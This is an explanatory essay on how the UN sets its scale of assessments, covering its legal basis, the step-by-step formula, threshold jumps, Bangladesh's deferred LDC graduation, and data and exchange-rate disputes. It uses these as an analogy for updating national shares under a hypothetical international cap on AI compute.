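# The UN scale of assessments as a model for updating compute quotas by formula

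## How the UN divides its budget, and why compute quotas raise the same problem

The United Nations divides its regular budget among its 193 member states using a table of percentages called the scale of assessments. Each state's percentage is its assessment rate, and the rates add up to 100 per cent. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopts a new table every three years. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the current rates, which run from 2025 to 2027. The United States owes 22 per cent of the budget, China 20.004, Japan 6.930 and Germany 5.692. Twenty-eight states, including Bhutan, Liberia and Tuvalu, owe the minimum of 0.001 per cent each.

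These figures come from a formula that starts with national income, gives relief to poorer and indebted countries, and applies a maximum and a minimum rate. For each new scale, the UN reruns the formula on newer data, so the shares change as economies grow or shrink, and countries don't have to negotiate 193 separate percentages. Any agreement that divides something among countries by percentages will eventually have shares that no longer fit the countries' circumstances. One such agreement, so far only an idea, would limit the computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI) and give each country a share of that limit.

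### The rule and the three-year cycle

Members must pay under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, which the United Nations' *About Finance and Budget* reproduces in full. Under the article's first paragraph, the General Assembly approves the budget. Under the second, the members bear the expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". The Charter contains no method for apportioning them, but the Assembly adopted a principle in its own rules of procedure. Rule 160, reproduced in the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*, calls for dividing the expenses "broadly according to capacity to pay".

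Capacity to pay means, roughly, that states contribute according to their income. The UN measures that income by gross national income (GNI), which is what a country's residents earn, including what they earn abroad. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) describes this measure as only "a first approximation". If two countries have the same GNI but one has ten times as many people, their shares of world income are equal, but the people of the larger country are far poorer and a given payment is a heavier burden on them. The formula makes some allowance for this, and some of the experts who prepare the scale want income per head to count for more. The word "broadly" also leaves room for rules that have little to do with capacity, such as the 22 per cent maximum.

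Rule 160 also governs how often the Assembly can revise the scale. Once the Assembly has fixed a scale, it is not to make a general revision for at least three years, unless relative capacity to pay has clearly and substantially changed. The United Nations report lists every scale since 1946, including a separate one for each year from 1948 to 1955. Three-year scales began with 1959–1961 and have continued since, apart from a break in the late 1970s.

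Fixing rates for three years lets states plan their payments, but it also means they pay based on old data. The experts calculated the present scale in June 2024 from income data through 2022, and those data will still determine what each state owes for 2027.

### Who does what

Three groups of people handle the scale before the General Assembly adopts it, and they have quite different jobs.

The Statistics Division of the UN Secretariat gathers the data. Every year it sends a questionnaire on national accounts to the member states' statistical offices. If a reply is missing or incomplete, the Division contacts the country and, if that fails, makes its own estimate from other sources, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF also supplies most of the exchange rates, and the World Bank supplies the figures on external debt. When the experts want to test a variant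 of the formula, the Division calculates the results.

The experts sit on the Committee on Contributions. The General Assembly appoints its eighteen members, no two of the same nationality, to three-year terms on the basis of geography, qualifications and experience. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, they meet once a year for three to four weeks, usually in June. They check the data for distortions, hear appeals from states that dispute their figures, and apply the formula. They also advise on Article 19 of the Charter, under which a state loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach two full years of contributions.

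The Assembly calls this committee a technical body and requires it to work strictly from "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". The committee says it tries to reach decisions without a vote, but its members still have political disagreements. At the 2024 session, some argued for a new protective limit on rates for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Better statistics can't settle this kind of disagreement because it is about who should pay.

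The Committee on Contributions only advises. Its report goes to the Fifth Committee, the General Assembly's committee for administrative and budgetary matters, on which all 193 states sit. The Fifth Committee negotiates a draft resolution and sends it to the Assembly for adoption. The resolution for 2025–2027 includes a reminder that fixing the scale "shall remain the prerogative of the General Assembly".

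In the last round, the diplomats adopted the rates the experts had calculated, at least for the states whose figures can be compared side by side. The calculation of June 2024 gave Australia 2.040 per cent, Brazil 1.411, Belgium 0.773 and Argentina 0.490, and the Assembly adopted exactly those rates in December. The delegates had to decide on the short list of elements that determine the rates: the measure of income, the number of years to average, the size of the relief for poorer states, and the maximum and minimum rates. In the debate summarised in the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*, Hungary's representative, speaking for the European Union, said the Fifth Committee's mandate was to determine the formula and not to question the data. She was objecting to a Russian amendment about the handling of UN statistics, and the Committee rejected the amendment.

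The percentages don't change between these rounds, but the subject remains on the agenda. The Committee on Contributions reviews the method every June, whether or not a new scale is due, according to the United Nations' *Sessions*. No new scale was due in 2025. That year, the draft resolution that the Fifth Committee sent to the Assembly under the scale's agenda item dealt with requests under Article 19, according to a United Nations report on that item.

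### Two decisions: how much, and who pays what part

Article 17 separates the size of the budget from its division, and the UN does so in practice too. The United Nations' *Assessments* defines an assessment as the money that the Assembly decides to raise for an approved appropriation, which the member states then share. So a state's bill is the total multiplied by that state's rate. The Assembly sets the total every year and the rates every three years.

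In December 2024 the budget total and the scale were both due for a decision. At one meeting the Fifth Committee approved a budget of $3.72 billion for 2025 without a vote, and approved the new scale by 151 votes to 5, with 1 abstention, after Russia asked for a recorded vote. A year later only the total was up for decision. The Assembly cut the budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Every state's rate stayed the same. The Secretary-General has proposed cutting a further $40.8 million for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026), and the same percentages will divide whatever total the Assembly approves.

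Brazil's bill fell first because its rate changed and then because the budget was cut. Its rate was 2.013 per cent in the scale for 2022–2024 and is 1.411 per cent in the present one. Leaving aside credits and other adjustments, its share of the 2025 budget is about $52 million, where at the old rate it would have been about $75 million. The 2026 budget cut lowered its bill again, to about $49 million. That cut lowered every state's bill in the same proportion, but the rate change shifted part of Brazil's share to other states. Because the rates must add up to 100 per cent, the other states' combined rates had to rise by the roughly 0.6 percentage points that Brazil's fell.

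This is why the division is, in principle, harder to negotiate than the total. States can all agree that a budget should be smaller or larger, but they can't all have a smaller share of it. The total can still be hard to settle. IISD describes the talks on the 2026 budget as running from 6 October to 30 December, over 20 plenary meetings and many informal ones, with heated debates about its size and scope. Having a formula for the shares didn't shorten those debates, but it meant that states didn't have to negotiate 193 assessment rates at the same time.

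The UN also uses the scale to divide other totals. The Assembly set the Working Capital Fund, a cash reserve, at $250 million for 2025. A United Nations assessment document for that year shows that the Assembly had member states advance the money according to the same scale. The UN also bases peacekeeping rates on the scale, adjusting them for different groups of states.

### Compute, a cap on it, and the shares

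Compute is short for computing power, the calculations that computer chips perform. To train an AI model, a developer has chips carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data, and each round slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. Training the most capable current models, called frontier models, takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Answering users' questions with a finished model also takes compute.

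A compute cap would be an agreed upper limit on computing power. It might cover all the computing power available for AI or only the part used to train frontier models, and existing proposals differ on such points. Either way, it would limit hardware and its use but would not directly limit ideas, so a developer who found a more efficient way to train could get a better model from the same allowance.

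No treaty caps the world's AI compute and no body allots shares of it, so there is no record of how states behave when compute shares need updating. The UN scale is a record of how states behave when they divide a bill. Any inference from it about compute is an argument by analogy and has to be justified as one.

Like the UN, a compute regime would need to make two decisions, one on the total cap and one on each holder's share of it. A holder is a state, or a firm under it, that receives a share. Its quota is the cap multiplied by its share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap is 1,000 units and a holder has 20 per cent, giving it a quota of 200. If the parties later raise the cap to 1,200 and the holder's share falls to 18 per cent, its quota rises to 216, so it may use more compute than before despite its smaller share. Had the cap stayed at 1,000, its quota would have fallen to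 180, and it would have had to switch machines off or leave them idle. The two decisions are formally separate, but how hard the parties fight over shares will probably depend on what they expect to happen to the cap.

States want low UN assessment rates because the rates determine how much they pay, whereas holders of compute quotas would presumably want high shares, which would let them use more compute. Holders would therefore complain that their shares were too low rather than too high, but these complaints would be no easier to satisfy, because the shares must still add up to 100.

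Countries would complain, because no division would stay reasonable for long. If negotiators shared out the cap according to the data centres each country had at signing, the countries that built early would benefit. Ten years later, one country with a small share may have a large economy, cheap electricity and several firms that want to train models, while another country's leading developer may have closed or moved abroad. Populations and incomes will have shifted as well. A division by income or population would perhaps take longer to become outdated, but it would not last either. A country whose share had fallen far behind its situation would have a growing reason to cheat or leave, while a country whose share had become too generous would have every reason to insist on keeping the original terms.

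The parties could respond with open renegotiation, bargaining over the shares themselves every few years with no formula that binds the result. This lets them take account of developments that no formula covered, but each party knows exactly how any proposal would change its share and can hold up the whole settlement for a better one. Alternatively, they could use indexation, agreeing once on a formula and its data sources and letting new data update the shares. A party that dislikes its new share then has to challenge the formula or the statistics, and a change to either will usually move other parties' shares too, some of them in directions its allies won't like.

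The UN's practice falls between indexation and open renegotiation. A formula produces the rates, but the Assembly has to adopt the formula afresh every three years and may alter any part of it. It has mostly chosen not to, and the scales since 2001–2003 have all used the same basic elements. The parties to a compute cap would have far more at stake than a share of a $3.45 billion budget. The UN's experience can help to answer whether they would show the same restraint, and therefore whether indexation would leave them with less to bargain over than open renegotiation would.

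## The calculation, step by step

The UN calculates every scale twice, once from the latest three years of income data and once from the latest six, and averages the two results. For the scale now in force, the base periods were 2020–2022 and 2017–2022. Both calculations follow the same steps.

Whenever a step takes points off one state, it has to add them to others. The rules for choosing those states differ from step to step, and their effects are large. Australia's assessment rate is about a quarter higher than its share of world income, entirely because of points taken off other states.

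An annex to the 2024 report of the Committee on Contributions contains the formulas. The UN also has a worked example of the six-year run. It includes Australia, a rich country; Bangladesh, which is on the UN's list of least developed countries; and the United States, which is at the 22 per cent maximum.

### Income and debt

The Statistics Division converts each year's GNI into US dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and averages the years. For the six-year run:

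average GNI = 1/6 × (GNI in year 1 ÷ exchange rate in year 1 + … + GNI in year 6 ÷ exchange rate in year 6)

The exchange rate here is the number of units of national currency per dollar. A state's first share is its average GNI as a percentage of the total for all 193 members. Australia's was 1.609 per cent and Bangladesh's was 0.445 per cent.

The next step deducts an assumed repayment of external debt, the money that a country's government, firms and households owe abroad. Interest on this debt already lowers GNI, but repayments of the principal don't. The formula assumes that countries repay their debts over eight years, so it deducts an eighth of the debt, or 12.5 per cent, for each year:

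debt-adjusted GNI = average GNI − 0.125 × average external debt

A country with a GNI of $100 billion and external debt of $40 billion would therefore count as having a GNI of $95 billion. Only countries below the World Bank's line for high-income economies qualify for this deduction.

The UN funds this relief by recalculating shares, not through a separate charge. The deductions reduce the world total by about 1.2 per cent. The UN then recalculates all the shares from the smaller total, so any state whose own GNI is reduced by less than that gets a larger share. This includes all the rich states, which have no deduction, and a few states with small deductions. According to the United Nations report, the adjustment applied to 124 states in 2024, but three of them did not benefit. Algeria's share, for example, rose from 0.180 to 0.181 per cent.

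Altogether this step moves only 0.766 points. In the six-year run it takes Australia to about 1.63 per cent and Bangladesh to about 0.44.

### Relief for low income per head

Far more points move at the next step, the low per capita income adjustment, which compares two numbers. One is the threshold, T, which is the average GNI per head of the UN's whole membership. The UN gets it by dividing the members' total GNI over the base period by their total population over the same years. T was $11,473 in the six-year run and $11,897 in the three-year run. The other number, y, is the state's own debt-adjusted GNI per head. If y is below T, the state's share falls by 80 per cent of the proportion by which y falls short:

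cut = 0.8 × (T − y) / T

new share = debt-adjusted share × (1 − cut)

The annex gives the example of a $5,000 threshold and a country whose income per head is $1,000. That income is 80 per cent below the threshold, and 80 per cent of that gives a cut of 64 per cent. Bangladesh's income per head is about a fifth of the world average, so it gets nearly the same cut, which lowers its share from about 0.44 to 0.160 per cent. A country with no income would get the largest possible cut, 80 per cent, and the cut falls to zero as y approaches T.

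As a side effect, a poor country's rate rises faster than its income. Suppose T is $10,000 and a country's income per head doubles from $2,000 to $4,000 while incomes elsewhere stay the same. Its share of world income roughly doubles, and its cut falls from 64 to 48 per cent. Its rate therefore goes from 36 per cent of its original share to 52 per cent of a share about twice as large, so it almost triples.

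The comparison between y and T is also slightly inconsistent, because debt is subtracted from y but not from T. If the UN had subtracted debt from both, T would have been $11,335 in the six-year run and the step would have moved 8.277 points instead of 8.537. The Committee has noted this as a possible alternative, but the Assembly kept the old definition of T for 2025–2027.

### Who pays for that relief

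The 8.537 points go to the states above the threshold, in proportion to their debt-adjusted shares, with the exception of the United States. The others had 37.540 per cent of debt-adjusted world income between them, so each one's share rises by

8.537 / 37.540 = 22.7 per cent

This takes Australia from about 1.63 per cent to about 2.00.

The United States is exempt at this step because the ceiling would later undo its contribution. Its debt-adjusted share was 25.118 per cent, already above the 22 per cent ceiling. If it helped to pay for the relief, its share would rise by about 3.4 points to 28.5 per cent. The ceiling would then shift those 3.4 points to nearly all the other members. By a rough calculation, about 1.4 points would go to the countries below the threshold, which the relief is meant to help. With the United States exempt, the other rich states pay for all of the relief.

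The Committee's 2024 report gives a different figure, a uniform 13.6 per cent increase in the shares of all states above the threshold. The total relief is the same, but the group that pays for it is larger because it includes the United States. This group held 62.658 per cent of debt-adjusted world income, and 8.537 / 62.658 is 13.6 per cent.

The results in the same report show that the actual calculation leaves the United States out of this step. Its share, averaged over the two runs, is 25.283 per cent both before and after. Australia's averaged share rises by 18 per cent, which is more than a 13.6 per cent surcharge could produce. So the 13.6 per cent seems to describe the adjustment without the United States exemption. The difference matters for working out what a country pays when it crosses the threshold, and the Committee uses the 13.6 per cent figure when it discusses that question.

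### The floor, the two ceilings and the average

After the relief measures, the UN applies three limits in turn. It first raises any state below 0.001 per cent to that rate and lowers the shares of the other states, again except the United States, in proportion. In the 2024 calculation, this raised fourteen states and lowered the others' combined share by at most 0.014 percentage points, too little to change Australia's share at three decimal places. A state at the minimum rate owed $31,509 for 2024.

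Since the scale has only three decimal places, a state that rises above the floor of 0.001 per cent moves to at least 0.002 per cent, which at least doubles its bill. The Committee considered adding a fourth decimal place to make these increases smaller. It observed that the sums were small and that every member should be able to afford them.

The next step caps the share of each least developed country at 0.010 per cent, however large its economy. Eight of the 45 countries on the list would otherwise have paid more: Angola, Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Nepal, Tanzania and Uganda. The cap lowers their combined share by 0.219 percentage points, and Bangladesh accounts for about 70 per cent of that reduction. The remaining states, except the United States and those at the floor, take on these points in proportion to their shares. This raises Australia's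 share by about 0.3 per cent. In the six-year run, Bangladesh's share drops from 0.160 per cent to 0.010 per cent.

The last limit is the general ceiling of 22 per cent, which the Assembly chose and which isn't derived from the formula. In the six-year run, it lowers the United States' share by 3.118 percentage points. The other states take on these points in proportion to their shares, except those at the floor or at the cap for the least developed countries. Countries with incomes well below the world average, such as India and Nigeria, therefore take on some of the points, which they don't do for the low-income relief. This step brings Australia's share to 2.088 per cent.

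The UN then averages the two runs. Australia ends at 2.040 per cent, so the three-year run must have given it 1.992. Bangladesh gets 0.010 per cent in both runs, and the United States gets 22. Recent years count for more because 2020 to 2022 appear in both runs. Each of those years makes up a third of the three-year run and a sixth of the six-year run, so its average weight is about a quarter. The years 2017 to 2019 appear only in the six-year run and have a weight of about a twelfth each.

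Some members of the Committee would rather average the income data first and run the formula once. The Statistics Division has tried this and found that it distributes the points somewhat differently. One likely reason is that a state can be above the threshold in one base period and below it in the other, and a single run would put that state on one side.

The United Nations report lists every state's share after each step, as an average of the two runs. Six of them, in per cent:

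| | Share of world GNI | After debt deduction | After low-income adjustment | After floor | After cap for least developed countries | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.621 | 1.641 | 1.940 | 1.940 | 1.946 | 2.040 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.316 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
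| Russia | 1.911 | 1.873 | 1.991 | 1.990 | 1.996 | 2.094 |
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |

### The jump at the income threshold

In most of the formula, a small change in a country's income makes a small change in its rate. The low-income adjustment is an exception at the threshold, T. A country just below T gets a cut close to zero, but once its income rises above T, it gets no cut and has to help pay for the cuts of countries below it.

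Two states could each have 1 per cent of debt-adjusted world income, with income per head 1 per cent below the threshold in the first and 1 per cent above it in the second. With the six-year run's figures, this step gives the first state a share of 0.992 per cent and the second a share of 1.227 per cent. The second state's share is nearly a quarter larger, although residents of the two states are about equally well off.

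The Committee calls this a discontinuity and measures it as the cut a state loses plus the surcharge it takes on. The Committee notes in its 2024 report that several states are close to the threshold, and that crossing it causes "a considerable amount of turbulence" in the results.

China seems to have made such a crossing in the latest scale. The states that received relief held 35.739 per cent of debt-adjusted world income in the scale for 2022–2024 and 17.354 per cent in the calculation of June 2024. Only China is large enough to account for most of that fall.

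The table suggests that China has crossed the threshold in only one of the two runs. A state below the threshold in both runs loses share at the low-income step, and a state above it in both gains about 18 per cent, as Australia does. China gains 5 per cent and Russia 6, so each must have been above the threshold in one run and below it in the other. China must have been below it in the six-year run, because the states that paid for relief in that run had a combined share of 37.540 per cent, which is too small to include China's 18 per cent share as well as those of Japan, Germany, Britain, France and the other rich countries. Averaging the two runs has therefore given China only half of its increase so far, and the second half will follow if its income per head stays above the world average.

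When a country this large crosses the threshold, it starts sharing the cost, so the other rich countries pay less. Judging by Australia's averaged figures, the surcharge was about 14 per cent in the three-year run, compared with 22.7 per cent in the six-year run.

China may also have hit the general ceiling. At that step the shares of Australia, Brazil, Germany and India each rise by 4.8 per cent, but China's rises by only 3.3 per cent. The rule exempts only the states at the floor and at the cap for the least developed countries, so China's share should have risen as much as the others unless it had reached 22 per cent in the three-year run and could rise no further. In that case, China's final rate of 20.004 per cent would be the average of 22 and 18.008. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the Committee's report mentions only one country as benefiting from the ceiling. If the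 inference is right, the ceiling already partly determines China's rate, which would come even closer to 22 per cent once China was above the threshold in both runs.

The Committee has looked at two ways of removing the jump. Under the first, which the UN used until 1979, all states would share the cost of the relief, including those that receive it. Under the second, the UN would treat low income like debt, subtracting the cut from the GNI of the poorer countries and recalculating all the shares from the smaller total. Removing 8.537 per cent of the total would raise every remaining share by about 9.3 per cent if the United States took part. This increase would be the same for states just below and just above the threshold, so crossing it would bring no extra charge.

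Both methods have the drawback that led the UN to change the rule in 1979. A country slightly below the threshold gets a small cut, and its share of the bill can be larger than the cut, so it counts as poor but pays more than it would with no relief. Under the second method, this would happen to every country within about 11 per cent of the threshold, which on the six-year figures means incomes per head between roughly $10,250 and $11,473. Countries poorer than that would still pay less than with no relief, but more than they do now.

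So far the Committee has not agreed on either method. Some members argue that large changes in rates often reflect real growth, and that the six-year base period already softens them. Others object to the swings when states receive relief in one scale and pay for it in another.

Changing the threshold would also affect the jump. The Committee has noted the option of fixing T in real terms, so that it would rise only with inflation. At present T moves with the world average, and a country can fall below it just because other countries have grown faster. A fixed T would make crossings easier to foresee, but a country that rose above it would still face a surcharge.

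The surcharge gets smaller only if there is less relief to pay for. If T were set at the World Bank's line for low-income countries, $1,053, the adjustment would move 0.131 points in the six-year run and the jump would almost disappear, but most of the relief would disappear too. Bangladesh would get none, because its income per head is more than twice that line.

From 1986 to 1998, the UN also applied a scheme of limits, which restricted how far a state's rate could rise or fall from one scale to the next. This softened jumps of every kind. But some states then paid rates that no longer matched their incomes while others made up the difference, and the Assembly phased the scheme out, with its effects gone by the 2001–2003 scale. According to a United Nations summary of the Committee's June 2025 session, members again agreed that the formula should have no scheme of limits, and again decided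 to study the discontinuity further.

This kind of jump is awkward for indexation. Near the threshold, revising a country's income or population figures by 1 or 2 per cent can change its rate by about a fifth. A government in that position has good reason to dispute the statistics, even if it accepts the formula.

### The jump on leaving the least developed category

The cap for the least developed countries produces a much larger jump, but only for countries with big economies. A country that leaves the list, a move the UN calls graduation, loses the cap at once. Nepal's rate would rise only from 0.010 per cent to 0.011, while Angola's would nearly triple. Bangladesh's would rise sixteenfold, from 0.010 per cent to 0.160, on the six-year figures, and to 0.168 per cent on the average of both runs. On the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, the averaged rate would raise Bangladesh's bill from $345,000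 to about $5.8 million.

On 29 October the General Assembly postponed Bangladesh's graduation from the list of least developed countries from 24 November 2026 to 24 November 2029, as bdnews24 reported in *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Nepal got the same extension. No country opposed the resolution, according to Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029*.

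It was Bangladesh's second postponement. The UN's Committee for Development Policy, the expert body that reviews the list, had recommended in 2021 that the country leave in 2024, and the UN then added two years because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029* reports that the interim government had kept to the 2026 date, but the government that took office this February applied for more time, citing the war in Ukraine, volatile energy prices, irregularities in the financial sector and the political transition since the 2024 uprising.

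UN dues can hardly have mattered much in this. Many markets admit products from the least developed countries duty-free, and 73 per cent of Bangladesh's exports benefit from such preferences, according to Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*. Without them, its exporters would have faced an average tariff of 12.5 per cent. An extra $5.5 million a year for the UN budget is trivial in comparison.

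Still, the decision changes the result of the formula. On the usual timetable, the Assembly will adopt the scale for 2028–2030 in December 2027. If Bangladesh had graduated in 2026, the Committee would have calculated its rate for those years without the cap. Bangladesh will now still be on the list when the Assembly decides, so it will presumably keep its rate of 0.010 per cent until the end of 2030, and the other members will go on paying the rest of what it would otherwise owe under the formula.

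The statistics alone would have led to a different outcome, because Bangladesh had met all three criteria for graduation (income per head, health and education, and economic vulnerability) in two successive reviews. Ajker Patrika reports that the Committee for Development Policy acknowledged that a domestic political transition is not grounds for more time under the rules, but thought Bangladesh's transition deserved consideration anyway. So one input to the formula is a status that states can extend by a vote in a separate proceeding, whatever the data show and for reasons unrelated to the scale.

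None of the smoothing options that the Committee discussed in 2024 would reduce the jump in Bangladesh's rate when it loses the cap, because they all concern the income threshold. Recalculating the rates every year wouldn't help either, since the cap would still apply in full one year and not at all the next. The old scheme of limits would have spread the increase over several scales. A cap that rose in stages after graduation could do the same for the few countries that need it, without limiting increases for other countries. The other members, who now cover the whole difference, would have to cover part of it for a few more years.

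## Data, exchange rates and how often to recalculate

Producing the income figures for the UN's formula takes a good deal of judgement, although applying the formula to them takes little. The Statistics Division has to estimate the incomes of countries that haven't reported them. The Committee on Contributions has to decide whether a country's exchange rate gives a believable income in dollars. The General Assembly then keeps the resulting assessment rates for three years, although newer data arrive every year.

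### Missing and revised figures

When the Committee calculated the present scale, it had no income data later than 2022 for the whole membership, and many of the 2022 figures were weak. The United Nations report of 2024 gives the number of states whose GNI figures came from each source:

| Year | State's own questionnaire | IMF or World Bank | Other official bodies | Estimate by the Statistics Division |
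|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 147 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 2018 | 146 | 41 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 144 | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| 2020 | 133 | 48 | 2 | 10 |
| 2021 | 124 | 50 | 2 | 17 |
| 2022 | 104 | 51 | 2 | 36 |

The Division based most of its 36 estimates for 2022 on official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces within its borders. To get from GDP to GNI, it had to add what residents earned abroad and subtract what foreigners earned in the country. GDP and GNI are fairly close for most countries.

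Still, 63 of the 75 estimates in the table fall in 2020 to 2022, the years that count the most because both of the formula's runs use them.

Official figures change too. Most statistical offices publish a provisional estimate of national income, then a revised one, then a final one, though some only publish provisional estimates. The Committee has compared adopted scales with what the formula would have produced from the revised data and found significant differences in some cases, but it didn't name the states or give amounts.

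Suppose a country reports an income of $100 billion for 2022 and later corrects this to $110 billion, the same as in every other year. Because 2022 has a quarter of the weight, the error makes the country's average income about 2.3 per cent too low, and its rate for 2025–2027 is too low by at least that much. The corrected figure will enter the scale for 2028–2030, where 2022 will have only a twelfth of the weight. But the formula has no step for recovering the shortfall, so the other members will have paid it for three years.

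The UN also lacks the data to use gross national disposable income, which a UN working group agreed in 1995 was in theory the best guide to capacity to pay. It is GNI plus transfers from abroad, such as the money that emigrants send home, minus transfers to other countries. By June 2024, 131 states had supplied this figure for 2017 but only 65 had done so for 2022, and those 65 accounted for 39.2 per cent of the 2022–2024 scale. The Committee therefore still uses GNI, though it continues to ask states for the missing data.

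The debt figures also have gaps. Eleven states qualified for the debt deduction but weren't in the World Bank's database. The UN asked for their figures through their missions in New York, and three supplied them. The Division estimated figures for any of the others that had previously supplied them for at least one year of the base period. Several of the rest were at the minimum rate, so a deduction wouldn't have changed their bills.

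### Disputed territories and populations

Some disagreements about data are disagreements about borders. In June 2024 one member of the Committee asked his colleagues to include in their report a text that would have moved Mayotte's data from France to the Comoros, added the Chagos Archipelago's data to Mauritius's and Kosovo's to Serbia's, and taken East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights out of Israel's figures. The text also called for using Russia's latest census.

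No other member supported the text. One objected that the Russian census included the population of Crimea, which the General Assembly regards as part of Ukraine. The proposer asked for a vote. Many members opposed this, since the Committee normally decides by agreement, and too few members were present for a valid vote. The proposer then dissociated himself from the whole table of calculated rates.

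Most of the territories in the proposal are too small to change any state's rate by much, but the census might have changed Russia's. Russia seems to have been above the income threshold in only one of the formula's two runs. Adding Crimea's people without adding income would lower Russia's income per head. If that put Russia below the threshold in both runs, its rate would drop from 2.094 per cent to less than 2 per cent, and other states would pay the difference.

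Population figures can change for ordinary reasons too. The UN's demographers estimate them from censuses, surveys and registers. When a country holds its first census in many years, they may have to revise its population for earlier years. Such a revision leaves national income unchanged but can change income per person, and so how poor the country appears.

### Converting incomes into dollars

The Division normally converts incomes using yearly averages of "market" exchange rates. These include rates that governments set and, for countries with several exchange rates, the principal one. If the IMF has no rate for a country, the Division uses the UN's operational rates, which the UN generally updates every month and describes as intended only for its internal record-keeping.

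An official exchange rate can become badly misleading when prices rise quickly. Suppose a country earns 1,000 billion units of its currency in a year and the official rate is 100 units to the dollar, so its income is $10 billion. The next year, prices rise by 50 per cent, but output stays the same and the government holds the official rate at 100. Income is now 1,500 billion units, which converts to $15 billion.

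One remedy is to adjust the exchange rate for the difference in inflation. If American prices rose by 5 per cent in the same year, the adjusted rate would be

100 × 1.50 / 1.05 = about 143 units per dollar

and the country's income would be $10.5 billion. For a poor country, the choice between $10.5 billion and $15 billion has an even larger effect on the UN rate, because a higher income also reduces its low-income relief. If the lower figure put its income per head at 30 per cent of the threshold, using the higher one throughout the base period would raise its share after that adjustment by about 76 per cent.

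The Committee uses two tests to find cases like this. The first compares the growth in a country's income per head, in dollars, with growth in the world as a whole. Growth is expressed as a factor, so a rise of 20 per cent is a factor of 1.2. The normal range is 0.67 to 1.5 times the world's factor. If the world's factor were 1.2, the range would be about 0.8 to 1.8.

The second test uses an index that measures whether a currency's exchange rate has kept pace with prices at home and in the United States. The normal range is 0.8 to 1.2 times the average for all members.

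A result outside these ranges prompts a review of the country's exchange rate, and the Committee decides case by case whether to replace the rate. At earlier sessions, the Committee had concluded that "no single criterion would automatically solve all problems satisfactorily". In 2024 it tested different ranges, as well as three-year and six-year average exchange rates, and found that none of these made the results more reliable.

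The tests pointed to seven states for the 2025–2027 scale. The Committee replaced the exchange rates of three: Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

| State | What other exchange rates did to its income in dollars | Committee's choice | Assessment rate, 2022–2024 | Calculated rate, 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | No material difference | Market rate | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Iran | Operational rates lowered it; inflation-adjusted rates gave more than operational rates | Inflation-adjusted rate for 2018–2022 | 0.371 | 0.386 |
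| Lebanon | All the alternatives made it much lower | Inflation-adjusted rate for 2018–2022 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| South Sudan | Inflation-adjusted rates lowered it | Market rate | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Sudan | Operational rates lowered it; inflation-adjusted rates gave more than operational rates | Market rate | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Venezuela | Market rates existed only for 2017; inflation-adjusted rates gave more than operational rates | Inflation-adjusted rate for 2017–2022 | 0.175 | 0.069 |
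| Yemen | No material difference | Market rate | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Iran's Deputy Foreign Minister had told the Committee that the market rate distorted the country's income and asked it to use the UN operational rate instead. The operational rate followed the rate in Iran's domestic currency-trading system, which, according to the minister, handled a major share of the country's external transactions. The Committee agreed that the market rate was distorting Iran's income but chose an inflation-adjusted rate, though one member sided with Iran. The adjusted rate gave a higher income than the operational rate would have, so Iran gained only part of what it had hoped for.

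Lebanon also appealed, citing its several exchange rates, its limits on cash withdrawals and the loss of almost two thirds of its central bank's hard-currency reserves. Lebanon's income was far higher at the market rate than at any alternative rate, so this was probably the clearest of the three cases.

Market rates for Venezuela were missing for five of the six years, so the Committee had to find a substitute. For the 2022–2024 scale, it had converted Venezuela's 2017–2019 income at operational rates, but for the present scale it used inflation-adjusted rates for those years, which gave a higher income across the new base period. Both methods are defensible, but a country's income in a past year shouldn't depend on when the UN calculates it.

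An inflation-adjusted exchange rate might have been better for South Sudan, whose assessment rate rose by 150 per cent, from 0.002 to 0.005. In its discussion of exchange rates, the Committee gave no separate reason for keeping the market rate for South Sudan.

Libya, which wasn't among the seven, also appealed, asking the Committee to review the exchange rate for its dinar. Its assessment rate was about to rise from 0.018 to 0.040 per cent, which would raise its bill on the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion from about $0.6 million to about $1.4 million. Libya had also supplied revised data that changed its GDP and GNI. The Committee saw no reason to depart from the criteria it applied to other states and kept the market rate.

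These decisions matter a good deal to the countries concerned but little to anyone else, because the three countries whose exchange rates were replaced together have only 0.477 per cent of the scale. If one of the largest payers had such an unreliable exchange rate, a similar decision could shift whole percentage points of the scale, and the other members would be unlikely to leave it to eighteen experts.

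### How old the data are

The years 2020 to 2022, with 2021 in the middle, have three quarters of the weight in the present scale, and 2017 to 2019, with 2018 in the middle, have the rest, so the weighted average year is

0.75 × 2021 + 0.25 × 2018 = 2020.25

The data are therefore about 4.75 years old, on average, when states pay for 2025, and 6.75 years old when they pay for 2027. These ages are approximate because the UN averages incomes in dollars, so years when a country's income was unusually high count more in its average.

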